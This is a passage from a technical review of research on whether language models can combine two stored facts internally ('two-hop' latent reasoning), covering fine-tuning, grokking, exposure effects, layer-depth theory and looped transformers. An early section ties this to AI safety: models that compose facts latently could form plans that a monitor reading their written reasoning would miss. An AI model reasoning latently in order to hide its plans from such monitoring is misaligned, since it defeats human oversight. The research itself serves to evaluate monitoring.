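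### From a curse to lessons

Balesni and colleagues first released this work in 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse*, subtitled "LLMs trained on A→B, B→C fail to learn A→C". The name echoes the reversal curse, the finding that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". In 2025 they revised the paper and renamed it *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*.

The old subtitle fits the results for Russ and Hay, but not those for Nadia and Scala. In the revised abstract, Balesni and colleagues call language models "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning" but leave open how this ability changes with model size. Their new conclusion is narrower because it concerns which facts models can combine and under what conditions.

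The lessons in the new title concern two ways to misread an experiment. Tests on real facts are prone to spurious success, in which a model appears to compose facts but has memorized the answer or taken a shortcut. Fine-tuning on invented facts is prone to spurious failure, in which a model that can compose facts appears unable to, because the experiment differs too much from the way large models normally learn.

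Both errors matter for AI safety, which originally motivated the work. If models could not combine even two facts internally, they would presumably have to write out any complicated plan, and people could look for dangerous plans by reading that reasoning. Someone who accepted the curse as a general law might therefore trust this kind of monitoring too much. Balesni and colleagues now suggest testing the monitoring directly, by having models attempt complex tasks while another model reads their reasoning.

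### How a new fact comes to support its implications

The experiment with Nadia builds on *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (2024). Feng, Russell and Steinhardt wanted to explain how a model that has just learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo can complete a sentence about the language spoken in his city.

Feng and colleagues divide the work among three groups of components, which together they call extractive structures. Each component is an attention head or an MLP at a particular layer and position in the text. "Informative" components store the new fact as changes to their weights. "Upstream" components process the prompt into a form that can trigger the stored fact, here a representation of John Doe. "Downstream" components turn the resulting output, Tokyo, into the answer, Japanese. The upstream and downstream components don't need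 to change when the model learns about John Doe, because pretraining has already built them.

To find the informative components, Feng and colleagues measured how much each one's new weights would help the original model. For a component C, the score is

I_C = R[W_C ← W′_C] − R

where R is the log-probability that the original model gives the correct answer, and the first term is the same quantity after C alone receives its fine-tuned weights W′_C. A high score means that C's new weights improve the answer by themselves. For downstream components, they left the weights alone and measured whether a component's output improved the answer when it received the input it would get in the fine-tuned model. For upstream components, they measured whether removing a component's output did more damage once the later layers contained the new fact.

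In one data set, the new fact came first, as with John Doe's home in Tokyo. In the other, it came second. For example, the model learned that John Doe was the mayor of Tokyo and had to name the mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji Temple. In both data sets, the model already knew the other fact, so these tests did not cover combining two invented facts.

Each data set had 20 names and 20 cities. Feng and colleagues ranked the 20 possible answers by the probability the model gave them and recorded how many came ahead of the correct one. A perfect model scores 0, and guessing gives an average of 9.5. The table shows the scores for OLMo-7b, an open model with 32 layers, after fine-tuning with some of its layers held fixed.

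| Layers kept fixed | New fact first | New fact second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| All | 9.25 | 9.5 |

The model recalled the new facts perfectly in every condition except the last, where it could not learn anything. But facts stored in the first 24 layers worked well as first hops and poorly as second hops, while facts stored in the last 8 layers did the opposite. A one-hop test would not have detected this difference.

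*Dynamic Weight Grafting* also distinguishes two ways a model can retrieve a fact it learned in fine-tuning. It can do so while processing the entity's name, or at the last position, just before it answers. For some facts the model needs both, and for others either one is enough.

The OLMo results also suggest a problem with Balesni and colleagues' attempt to store the facts in the right order. They put the birthplaces, which were the second-hop facts, in layers 12 to 24 of Llama, which has 32 layers, like OLMo. OLMo had trouble using second-hop facts unless training could change its last 8 layers. If Llama is similar, the birthplaces were above the marriages but still too low, and the attempt was not a fair test of layer order.

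A score of 1.8 is also lenient, since it can mean that one or two wrong answers often rank ahead of the right one, so it can't be compared with the 20% accuracy on questions like Nadia's. The results also depended on the training settings. At a learning rate about three times higher, OLMo still learned the facts but generalized much less well to their implications. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B showed the same pattern more weakly, and did worse when the new fact came second.

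Feng and colleagues also proposed an explanation for how extractive structures form. Suppose that during pretraining a model has already learned where someone lives and is then trained on a sentence implied by that fact, such as one about the language spoken in that person's city. The model can memorize the sentence separately or learn to derive it from the stored fact. Learning to derive it would build a structure that also works for facts the model learns later. This should happen only if the model learns the fact before it is trained on the implication.

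To test this, they assigned an animal to each city and made up two relations, "dax" and "wug". If John Doe dax Tokyo, and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then John Doe wug the tiger. They trained the model on the dax facts and their wug implications for 80 names, then taught it only the dax facts for 20 new names and tested it on the implications. It did much better when the first round of training presented the facts before the implications, or mixed the two, than when the implications came first. The model still generalized a little when the implications came first, which the hypothesis does not explain.

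They then tried to transfer the structure to another copy of the model. They subtracted the weights after training on the facts, W_F, from the weights after further training on the implications, W_F,Impl. They added the difference to a copy that had learned a different set of facts, F′:

W_graft = W_F′ + (W_F,Impl − W_F)

The copy should derive new implications from its own facts if the difference contained a way of deriving implications, but reproduce the old ones if it contained only memorized implications. The copy's score on the new implications improved from 9.13 to 1.13, compared with 8.38 for a control that transferred weights from training on the implications alone. The copy also scored 3.30 on the old implications, which is better than chance, so the difference contained some memorized answers as well.

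### Are fine-tuned facts different?

Balesni and colleagues' negative result might be due more to fine-tuning than to any difficulty with composition. They raise this objection and cite Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), who examined whether fine-tuning gives a model new capabilities or only modifies those it already has. The fine-tuning data, a few thousand sentences about couples, is also much smaller and less varied than the text from which a model normally learns a fact.

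Balesni and colleagues reply that training on 30 wordings of each fact taught the models the facts and not just the sentences. They cite the models' good results with written reasoning as evidence. They also point out that the reversal curse affects both fine-tuned and pretrained facts, which suggests that models represent the two similarly.

Neither argument is conclusive. A model that reasons in writing needs to recall only one fact at a time, so its success doesn't show that it stored the facts in a form it can chain internally. And two kinds of fact can share one weakness but differ in other ways.

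The experiments with one real fact are more informative. Llama used what it learned about Nadia, and OLMo used what it learned about Tokyo's mayor, so fine-tuning can leave facts in a form that is usable in either position, at least in some models and with suitable training settings. Balesni and colleagues do not settle why composition failed when both facts were invented, but they note that their fixed ratio of one two-hop fact to every two one-hop facts may have provided too little training incentive for composition.

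Facts from pretraining are not all equally usable either. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which support further inferences, from "inert" facts, which a model can recall but cannot use for such inferences on a given task. In one test, a model is trained to answer "crab" for Paris and then checked to see whether it also answers "crab" for Munich. Recall predicted such generalization less well than how easily a linear function could read the relevant facts from the model's internal state before fine-tuning. These are statistical generalizations, not two-hop deductions, but they too show that a model can know a fact without being able to draw further inferences from it.

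The dax experiment suggests another explanation for the failure with Russ and Hay. Tokyo's link to the tiger was as artificial as Hay's link to Showing, and the model learned it after its original pretraining. Yet the model could apply it to new people, perhaps because it had already used that link to derive implications for other names, whereas no composed example had included Hay's birthplace as a step. Researchers can test this explanation more directly in small models trained from scratch.

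## Small transformers trained from scratch on known data

Researchers who train a model from scratch can generate the facts at random, so that nothing about a person makes one city a more likely birthplace than another. They can also choose which facts appear as steps in composed examples. If the model then fails a two-hop question, they can rule out missing knowledge and the peculiarities of fine-tuning as causes.

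A researcher who trains such models gives up realism in return. The models are small and have few layers, the entities in their training data are often meaningless symbols, and the data is far more uniform and repetitive than ordinary text.

### Learning to compose long after memorizing

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, generated a random knowledge graph, a set of entities joined by labelled links. The graph in their main experiment had 2,000 entities and 200 kinds of relation. Each entity had 20 of these relations, chosen at random, and each relation led to another random entity, giving 40,000 one-hop facts.

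They set aside 2,000 of the 40,000 facts (5%) as unexposed facts, which appeared in training only on their own. The other 38,000 were exposed facts, which could also serve as steps in composed examples. Each composed example gave the model a head entity and two relations and required the answer entity, without naming the bridge. The training data contained all 40,000 one-hop facts and 273,600 composed examples, or 7.2 for every exposed fact. The composed examples covered about 38% of the roughly 722,000 chains that the exposed facts allow, which left many unseen chains for testing.

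The model was an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer. After about 14,000 training steps, it had over 99% accuracy on both the one-hop facts and the composed examples in its training data, but its accuracy on unseen questions about exposed facts had never exceeded 9.2%. Most experimenters would have stopped training there and concluded that the model could only memorize.

Wang and colleagues kept training the model, and its accuracy on the unseen questions slowly rose to almost 100%. This took about 50 times as many steps as fitting the training data had. At 512 examples per step, the model had by then gone through that data more than 1,100 times. Generalization that comes long after a model has fit its training data is called grokking.

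The model scored zero on questions that chained two unexposed facts, even after 2 million training steps. It had learned these facts and could compose others, but that ability did not extend to the unexposed ones.

The number of composed examples per exposed fact determined how quickly the model learned to compose. With 18 examples per fact, it answered 96.7% of the unseen questions correctly before it had finished fitting the training data, although that many examples cover about 95% of all possible chains. Adding entities while keeping this ratio fixed did not change the pattern. Larger models needed fewer steps, and giving each entity a two-part name slowed learning, but neither change affected which questions the model could eventually answer.

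### Two lookups at different depths

Wang and colleagues combined two methods to study how the trained model found its answers. The logit lens converts a vector from the middle of the network into word probabilities, as if it had come from the last layer. Causal tracing replaces one of these vectors with the corresponding vector from a slightly different question to test whether the answer changes.

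The model reads a composed question as a sequence of three symbols, which in the running example would be "Russ", "spouse" and "birth city". By the fifth of the eight layers, the vector at "spouse" represents the bridge entity, Hay, while the vector at "birth city" still represents only the relation. The upper layers then combine the two and retrieve the answer, Showing.

The bridge entity was readable at that position throughout, even before the model could answer unseen questions. For a long time, though, replacing the vector that represented it hardly affected the answer. Its influence grew as accuracy on unseen questions rose. Wang and colleagues infer that the model first memorized an answer for each combination of head entity and two relations, and only later learned to perform the second lookup.

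### Why memorizing gives way to composing

Wang and colleagues use an efficiency argument to explain why a model that already fits its training data would change its method. Their rough proxy for complexity is the number of stored items.

Let F be the number of one-hop facts, X the number of exposed facts, and φ the number of composed examples per exposed fact. A model that memorizes everything stores the one-hop facts and every composed answer:

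N_mem = F + φX = 40,000 + 7.2 × 38,000 = 313,600

A model that composes needs the one-hop facts in its lower layers for the first lookup, and a second copy in its upper layers of the facts it uses for the second lookup. At most, it stores every fact twice:

N_gen ≤ 2F = 80,000

The model memorizes first, but composing fits the same data while storing only about a quarter as many items. Training also includes weight decay, which keeps shrinking the model's weights and so favours solutions that need smaller weights. Once the training error is almost gone, weight decay can gradually move the model from memorizing to composing.

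The argument also explains the other results. At 18 composed examples per fact, memorizing would require storing 724,000 items, while composing would still require no more than 80,000, so the pressure to switch is much stronger. Doubling the number of entities doubles both totals, so their ratio stays the same, which fits the finding that the size of the data set did not matter. The argument also implies that stronger weight decay should speed up grokking, and Wang and colleagues confirmed this.

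But nothing in it favours a second copy of the unexposed facts. The model needs a copy of a fact in its upper layers only if some training example uses that fact as a second step, and none uses the 2,000 unexposed facts that way. Copying them would take more storage without reducing the training error. The most efficient solution therefore stores 40,000 facts in the lower layers and 38,000 of them again in the upper layers. Given a question about two unexposed facts, the model still finds the bridge entity, as Wang and colleagues checked, but its upper layers don't contain the second fact.

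A second task supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 entities numerical attributes, such as age, and trained a model to tell which of two entities had the higher value. This also requires two stored facts, but the model can retrieve both at once in its lower layers, so one copy of each is enough. The model again generalized only after long training, but this time it also succeeded with unexposed facts. Composition therefore seems to be difficult because the second lookup depends on the result of the first. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.5 could add two recalled numbers but could rarely use the sum to look something up.

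### Which of the two facts needs exposure

Wang and colleagues tested unexposed facts only in pairs, so they could not tell whether a single unexposed fact would cause failure. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested these cases separately in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, using a graph of the same size, the same 95:5 split, and 3,000 test questions of each type.

| First fact | Second fact | Result on unseen questions |
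|---|---|---|
| Exposed | Exposed | Success, after a period of memorizing |
| Unexposed | Exposed | Success, but later still |
| Exposed | Unexposed | Failure |
| Unexposed | Unexposed | Failure |

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026. They built their graph with the same method, so their result shows that the pattern is repeatable but gives little evidence about whether it holds for other kinds of data.

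The model learns to use a fact as the second step only if the fact appears in that position in composed training examples. Ye and colleagues removed some facts from the second position in every composed training example but left them in the first. The model then failed the test questions that used those facts second, while its other answers were unaffected. This requirement is easy to miss in an ordinary run, because each exposed fact serves as a second step about seven times on average and almost none is left out. The model also learned sooner to use facts that had appeared more often in the second position.

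So for the model to use "Hay was born in Showing" as the second fact, it must have been trained on another question whose second step was Hay's birthplace. A question about Hay's sister's employer would not be enough, and a question about where Russ's boss was born would count only if his boss was Hay.

This requirement doesn't apply to the first fact because attention in these models can't draw on later words. At "spouse", the model computes the same vector whether the question ends there or goes on to "birth city". Training on the single fact that Russ is married to Hay therefore also trains the first step of any longer question that begins the same way.

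This only helps if the model represents Hay in the same form whichever fact led to her, which depended on the mix of training data. When 80% of the facts were exposed, the model learned to use unexposed facts in the first position, but at 50% and 30% it did not. It also failed to learn this when Ye and colleagues trained it on the composed examples and the unexposed one-hop facts but not the exposed ones.

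Ye and colleagues call the success with unexposed first facts illusory because it depends on an accidental overlap between two question formats. That seems too dismissive, since the model correctly answers new questions using a fact it was trained on only in isolation. But the overlap is a good reason to doubt that the result holds for every wording. "Where was Russ's spouse born?" follows the order used in the experiment, whereas "the birth city of the spouse of Russ" puts Russ after both relations.

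The experiments also include a case where a model can use a fact it cannot state. Ye and colleagues trained one model on composed examples without the exposed one-hop facts behind them, and it still learned to answer unseen two-hop questions, though more slowly. In a variant that kept the unexposed one-hop facts, the model could at first state some of the one-hop facts missing from its training, presumably because it had worked them out from the composed examples. It later lost this ability, while its accuracy on two-hop questions kept rising. Latent composability counts only questions whose separate facts the model can state, so it would exclude these successes.

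### A hundred thousand invented lives

Karmim and colleagues studied the same question using invented biographies in English rather than meaningless symbols. Each of their 100,000 people has six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. They split the people into two halves and kept all friendships and enmities within each half. Only people in the first half appeared in composed examples.

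They tried nine formats for the additional training data. A composed sentence could omit the bridge entity, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford", or name it, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford". They also wrote facts as entity-relation-value triples in a fixed notation. They pretrained a small GPT-2 model on each mixture, fine-tuned it on questions about three-quarters of the exposed people, and tested it on the remaining exposed people and on the unexposed half. The table shows two-hop accuracy.

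| Added to the biographies | Exposed people | Unexposed people |
|---|---|---|
| One-hop facts as triples | 1% | 1% |
| Sentences that omit the bridge | 54% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the bridge | 2% | 2% |
| Triples that omit the bridge | 71% | 1% |
| Triples that name the bridge | 2% | 2% |
| Both kinds of triple | 69% | 1% |
| Both kinds of sentence | 68% | 1% |
| Both kinds of sentence and triple | 76% | 1% |
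| All of these | 71% | 1% |

No format helped with unexposed people. A Llama-style model did no better, scoring 78% on exposed people in its best format and 1% on unexposed people. Forgetting cannot explain the difference between the two groups. With the format that gave 76%, the GPT-2 model still answered 82% of the one-hop questions about unexposed people, but when it could state both facts, it combined them 0% of the time.

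Composed sentences that named the bridge did not help by themselves. When Delia Crane's name comes just before her birthplace, the model can predict Ashford from her name without working out who Marcus's friend is. This also qualifies the earlier finding that two facts are easier to combine when they appear in one document, because here putting the head entity and the answer in the same sentence did not help.

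The 76% for exposed people is harder to interpret than the 1% for the others. Karmim and colleagues kept the test questions out of fine-tuning but do not report removing the corresponding composed facts from pretraining. A model that had read "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" could answer the question about his friend's birthplace by recalling that sentence.

The reported results give some reason to suspect that part of the model's 76% accuracy on exposed questions comes from recall. Its accuracy was 60% on the exposed questions whose two facts it could state, but a model that was chaining facts should do better when it knows both. The same pattern appears in all six formats that produced any success. This is only a hint, because the two sets of figures may come from somewhat different runs.

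The failure with unexposed people is well supported, but it covers only one row of the four-way table. Friends and enemies always came from the same half, so every question about an unexposed person chained two unexposed facts. The experiment therefore does not test whether an unexposed person with an exposed friend would have been easier. The results of Ye and colleagues suggest failure there too, given that only half the population was exposed.

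These models answered only 1 to 2% of three-hop questions correctly, even for exposed people, whose composed sentences never had more than two hops.

### Longer chains need far more examples

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how much training longer chains require. They arranged 500 named people in five tiers of 100 and linked each person to people in the tier above through 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "advisor". A small GPT-2 model learned everyone's profile and a sample of questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" They chose these questions at random, so almost every relevant fact served as a step in several of them. The test therefore measured whether the model could combine facts in new ways when it had already used those facts to answer other multi-step questions.

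The table gives the smallest training set they tried that brought accuracy on unseen questions above 80%.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Each additional hop took ten times as many questions, although these made up a shrinking share of all possible questions. Yao and colleagues tested only one number of two-hop questions, 20,000. Fewer might have been enough, in which case the true growth is steeper. The model's score jumped from 6.3% with one million four-hop questions to 100% with two million. On a smaller data set with 10 relations, three hops took 5 times as many questions as two, and four hops took 20 times as many.

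A longer chain involves more facts and allows many more sequences of relations. Yao and colleagues tested which of these makes longer chains require more training questions. With 20 relations, there are 400 possible sequences for two hops and 160,000 for four. They restricted the first two steps of the four-hop questions to a single relation each, which brought the number back to 400. The model then learned four hops from the original 20,000 questions, so the need for more questions comes mainly from the variety of sequences.

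Teaching shorter chains first considerably reduced the number of training questions needed. A model that started with two-hop questions, then added three-hop and then four-hop ones, needed 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million, or 232,000 questions in total including the shorter ones. When Yao and colleagues mixed all the lengths together from the start, the model still needed the full 2 million. In the staged version, the early layers learned the first lookup before later training built on it.

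More hops also took more layers. On the smaller data set, two layers gave 31% accuracy on two-hop questions and three layers gave 96%. Three-hop questions needed four layers to get past 90%, and four-hop questions needed five. Yao and colleagues back this up with a theorem, which states that for some sets of relations a transformer answering k-hop questions needs at least

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

layers, where p is the number of bits in each stored number, d the length of the vectors, and H the number of attention heads per layer. It assumes that the model's pattern of attention does not depend on the head entity. The bound grows with k, as claimed, but it is extremely weak at realistic sizes. For a small GPT-2 with 16-bit numbers, d = 768 and H = 12, it would not require a second layer until the chain was over a million hops long. The practical evidence for a depth requirement is in the experiments.

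### Why a new fact might combine with an old one

In the fine-tuning experiments, Llama could sometimes combine a new fact about Nadia with an old one about Scala, but it never combined Russ's marriage with Hay's birthplace. The exposure rule could explain this difference, although the link to the result about Nadia is an inference. Ye and colleagues suggest only that their rule may be one reason large models fail to combine facts they learned separately.

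Nadia's preference for Scala was new and unexposed, but it came first in the chain, where the rule allows unexposed facts. The second fact, that Martin Odersky created Scala, was old, and the pretraining data probably included text that required it as a second step, such as a page crediting Odersky with the language behind Apache Spark without naming Scala. For Russ and Hay, both facts were new and no composed example had used either, so they belong in the bottom row of the four-way table.

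The efficiency argument supports the same conclusion. For the 450 couples whose composed questions were in the training data, memorizing means storing 900 one-hop facts and 450 composed answers, or 1,350 items. Composing means storing the 900 facts and a second copy of up to 450 birthplaces, for a total of up to 1,350. By this count, composing would have saved little storage. In a random graph, many chains share the same second fact, so one extra copy in the upper layers can replace many memorized answers. Hay's birthplace was used only for the question about Russ, whereas facts about Scala can be used in questions about everyone and everything connected with the language.

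The experiment with invented animals also fits, because the new fact was again the first step and the model had already used Tokyo's link to the tiger as a second step.

An earlier result with OLMo conflicts with a strict exposure rule. After OLMo learned who the mayor of Tokyo was, the test questions used this fact as the second hop, although it had never appeared in a composed example. The rule predicts failure, but OLMo ranked the correct name far above chance, so the rule looks more like a strong tendency in large models than a law. Perhaps fine-tuning sometimes writes a fact into upper layers that pretraining has already prepared for such lookups.

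It is also uncertain how much exposure ordinary text provides. Karmim and colleagues found that composed sentences helped only if they left out the bridge entity, but writers usually name the person or thing they are talking about. They leave open whether related facts that appear near each other in long documents could have the same effect.

An experimenter could easily test this explanation by teaching a model that a new person is married to someone whose birthplace was already used in composed training examples, then asking where the new person's spouse was born. The exposure rule predicts that the model will do better here than with Russ, provided it has learned to compose at all.

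### How much carries over to large models

Experiments with small models show that an ordinary transformer can learn to chain stored facts in a single forward pass. They also show that a transformer can know two facts and a general method for combining facts, yet still be unable to combine those two.

The numbers carry over less well. Wang and colleagues' model went through its data more than a thousand times, whereas developers usually train large models on most of their text only a few times. The successful runs also relied on a lot of composed data. Ye and colleagues argue that their proportions are plausible for real text because most entities appear in richly connected contexts and few in isolation, but they did not measure this.

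A random graph also removes regularities that might help a real model. Knowing that someone was born in Finland makes many other facts about them more likely, and a model could use these patterns to store or retrieve facts more efficiently. In the artificial data, every entity has the same number of relations, all arbitrary. Real knowledge is uneven, with some facts repeated in thousands of documents and others stated once.

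Model size is another gap. Yao and colleagues found the same growth in required data with a pretrained GPT-2 model and with larger versions of up to 774 million parameters. Ye and colleagues went up to 1.5 billion, where the model could still use unexposed first facts, but its accuracy on them fluctuated widely. Karmim and colleagues argue that size is irrelevant because additional parameters cannot supply a missing training signal. Their argument is persuasive for the invented people in their data set, who appear nowhere else, but less so for a model trained on much of the public web, which could have supplied the missing signal without anyone planning it.

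GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, appears to manage chains of about four or five hops. This is a further reason to be cautious about assuming that each hop takes ten times as many examples in ordinary text. If it did, chains that long should be almost impossible to learn, since few writers compose sentences that skip three intermediate steps. Ordinary text contains many more short chains than long ones, which may have some of the same effect as Yao and colleagues' staged training. Astra is also a looped transformer, so it may not need a second copy of each fact.

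## Why the second step fails and what recurrent models change

A standard transformer can store the fact that Hay was born in Showing, identify Hay as Russ's spouse, and still fail to answer "Showing" when asked where Russ's spouse was born. It may have too few layers to do the computation, in which case no amount of training data will help. Training may not lead it to learn the computation, in which case different examples might be enough. Or it may store Hay's birthplace in layers that come before the point where it identifies Hay, in which case a network that can return to its earlier layers should do better.

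### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved that a single transformer layer can't reliably compose two functions if the functions are large enough. In their problem, the prompt lists many people's mothers, then many people's professions, and ends by asking for the profession of John's mother. Let n be the number of entries in each list, H the number of attention heads in the layer, d the length of the vector each head produces, and p the number of bits in each stored number. The layer must sometimes fail if

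H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

The right side is the number of bits needed to specify the list of professions. The left side is the number of bits about that list that can reach the position where the model answers. Each head passes on only a weighted average of the vectors in the prompt, so the whole list contributes only d numbers to the head's weighted sum and one to its total weight. If the list contains more information than the heads can pass on, some different lists will produce identical values at the answering position. The model would need only one entry if it had already identified John's mother, but a single layer has to gather everything in one step, before the model can identify her.

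One layer of a small GPT-2 has 12 heads that each produce 64 numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the left side is 12,480, so the bound applies to lists of more than about 1,220 entries. With 2,000 entries, the formula gives an error rate of at least 14% for the layer, averaged over all possible lists and questions.

This doesn't explain the failure with Russ and Hay. The lists are in the prompt and have to pass through attention, but a function stored in the weights doesn't. Real models also have many layers, so one layer can find John's mother and a later one her profession. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their bound breaks down for multiple layers, and Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer that could follow chains in its prompt almost perfectly.

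Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a result for deeper models. It covers decoders, the usual design for language models, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones. A decoder with L layers can't compose L functions in sequence if

Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt. With L + 1 layers, a very small model can do it. So a single extra layer can make an enormous difference in principle, but the bound has no practical effect on two-hop questions. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, and a model with GPT-2's dimensions would meet the condition only if its prompt had more than 10^1,000 tokens.

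In the experiments with small transformers, the same eight-layer model that fails on unexposed facts correctly answers nearly every question about exposed ones, so eight layers are enough for the computation.

### Why learning A to B and B to C need not teach A to C

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, examined how individual training steps change a model's weights. In the simplest case, the model is a table with a row for each input token and a column for each possible next token. The entry W(A, B) is the model's score for B after A, and the model converts the scores in a row into probabilities. Training on the example "A to B" with learning rate η changes the entries in row A as follows:

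- W(A, B) rises by η(1 − P(B | A)).
- W(A, v) falls by ηP(v | A) for every other token v.

The score for C after A therefore falls slightly. Training on "B to C" then raises C's score in row B but doesn't change row A. The model has learned both facts, but it is no more likely to answer C when given A. The reversal curse has a similar explanation, since raising the score for B after A doesn't change the score for A after B.

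The rows are this independent only if each token has a separate vector. Zhu and colleagues proved their results for models close to this one and for one-layer transformers under certain assumptions, and they report matching experiments with deeper transformers. Their argument explains why a model that learns the separate facts doesn't automatically learn to compose them. It doesn't rule out a deeper model learning to compose them, and Wang and colleagues' model did so when its training data included enough composed examples.

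A small change to the training data can change how even a one-layer model behaves. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) added a task they call the identity bridge, in which the model sees a bridge entity and has to repeat it, so that "Hay" leads to "Hay". The rest of the training data was one-hop facts, with no composed examples.

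Lin and colleagues' simplified model also uses a table of scores and answers a question by adding up the rows for all its tokens. But this table is the product of two matrices, so training favours tables whose rows share patterns. Hay's row must give high scores to Hay, for the repetition task, and to Showing, Hay's birthplace. Russ's row needs a high score only for Hay. The simplest solution reuses the pattern from Hay's row, which also gives Russ a preference for Showing. The relation tokens then shift the scores towards people or cities. For the simplest version of the task, with enough entities, Lin and colleagues proved that this model answers every two-hop question correctly if it trains on the repetition examples and every one incorrectly if it doesn't.

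The repetition examples also helped GPT-2 and small models built like Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma. These models were almost perfect with only one first-hop relation, but their accuracy fell steadily as the number of relations rose to nine. In GPT-2, stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights prevented much of this decline. When the researchers kept repetition examples for only some of the bridge entities, accuracy closely matched the proportion they kept.

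The one-layer model links Russ directly to Showing without ever looking up Hay's birthplace. Lin and colleagues describe this link as a shortcut. Such a link is less useful if Russ is also connected to other cities through his boss and his sister. It also weakens the case for using invented facts as a control, because a model can form the link even if no training document mentions Russ and Showing together.

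Lin and colleagues found signs of similar links in large pretrained models after fine-tuning them on real one-hop facts. When a model learned to answer a two-hop question, it also became more likely to give the same answer to a prompt that left out the first relation, such as one asking in which city a novel was born. They suggest that pretraining already provides a form of identity bridge, because models learn to repeat text. But that can't be sufficient for composition, since Balesni and colleagues' models could presumably repeat Hay's name and still performed at chance.

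### Measuring whether a model stores facts twice

Wang and colleagues concluded that a standard transformer needs a second copy of each fact in its upper layers. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) tested this by measuring how much information a model can hold. Earlier work had found that a fully trained transformer can store about 2 bits of factual information per parameter. A model that needs two copies of each fact should therefore be able to store only about half as many facts.

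The researchers invented between 1,000 and 250,000 people, each with 17 randomly chosen relations to other people and four other properties, such as an employer. If S is the number of bits in all the one-hop facts, a model needs about S bits to store all the facts once, 2S to store them twice, and 17S to memorize every two-hop answer separately.

For 10,000 people, each relation takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, so the relations alone take about 2.3 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model would need about 1.1 million parameters to store them once, 2.3 million to store them twice, and 19 million to memorize every combination. These requirements differ enough that training models of different sizes can distinguish between them.

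Johnston and colleagues trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters. When the models had to answer immediately, their capacity fit the estimate for storing two copies of the facts much better than either alternative. With chain of thought, their capacity exceeded that estimate and approached the one for a single copy, because each lookup gets its own forward pass. Some very small models memorized each two-hop answer separately, although they would have done better by composing.

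The measurement relies on an assumed capacity of 2 bits per parameter, but models trained with the same settings on only one-hop questions reached about 1.6. Johnston and colleagues also couldn't find the bridge entity using probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal vectors. Still, the models' answers to new kinds of questions also fit the two-copy account, so the probes may have missed a bridge entity that the models do represent.

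### Upper layers that only pass on an answer

A model with room for two copies of a fact still has to learn the second copy in a usable form. Zhang and colleagues explain why one-hop training doesn't achieve this in their eight-layer transformer. When the model reads "Hay" and "birth city", its lower layers find Showing, and its upper layers only have to convert that representation into an output. When the question asks for the birth city of Russ's spouse, the lower layers find Hay, and the upper layers have to look up Showing from the representation of Hay. If Hay's birthplace was never the second step in a training example, the upper layers haven't been trained to do this lookup.

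Zhang and colleagues used a patching experiment to check that the first step was working. They took a composed question from the training data and replaced the vector for its bridge entity with a vector for the same entity from a different one-hop fact. For example, the question might ask where someone's boss was born, where the boss is Hay and Hay was born in Showing. The replacement would be the vector that the model forms for Hay when it reads about Russ's spouse. If the model still answers Showing, it represents Hay in a compatible form in both contexts.

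Early in training, these replacements usually failed. They began to succeed with vectors from exposed facts as the model learned to answer unseen questions about such facts. Later they also succeeded with vectors from unexposed facts, as the model learned to use those facts in the first position. Inserting random noise instead damaged the answers, so the model relied on the vector. The model's failure with unexposed second facts therefore had to occur after it found the bridge entity.

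Zhang and colleagues then tested what the upper layers were doing. For one-hop questions, a linear function could predict the model's final vector almost perfectly from the vector leaving layer 5. It did much worse for two-hop questions, which suggests that the upper layers were still doing substantial computation. When they blocked the relation from attending to the entity in layers 6 to 8, one-hop answers barely changed, because the model had already found them. When they blocked the second relation from attending to the bridge entity's position in the same layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero.

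These tests show that the two kinds of question differ, but not that the difference causes the failure. The first remedy is stronger evidence because it changes only what the upper layers learn. Zhang and colleagues trained layers 6 to 8 on the unexposed facts, using internal vectors for the entity and relation instead of tokens. The model was trained on no composed questions about these facts, but it became much better at using them as second steps. A standard transformer can therefore do the second lookup, but ordinary one-hop training doesn't require it to learn how.

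This remedy took only 7,750 steps, but it started from a model that had already trained for 3.5 million steps and developed consistent representations. The researchers also had to know which layer to train and where to find suitable vectors, which would be much harder in a large language model.

### Running the same layers again

The second remedy made the top four layers share weights with the bottom four. This turns the model into a looped transformer, which can find Hay in the first pass and use the same stored birthplace in the second.

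The early layers also need the bridge entity in a form they can use. Zhang and colleagues compared the bridge entity's vector early in the second pass with the vector the model forms when it reads the entity's name. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.81. At the corresponding layers of the standard model, it was about 0.

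The table shows the looped models' accuracy on unseen two-hop questions. The last two columns cover questions whose second fact is unexposed, where a standard model fails.

| Model and data | Both facts exposed | Only first unexposed | Only second unexposed | Both unexposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
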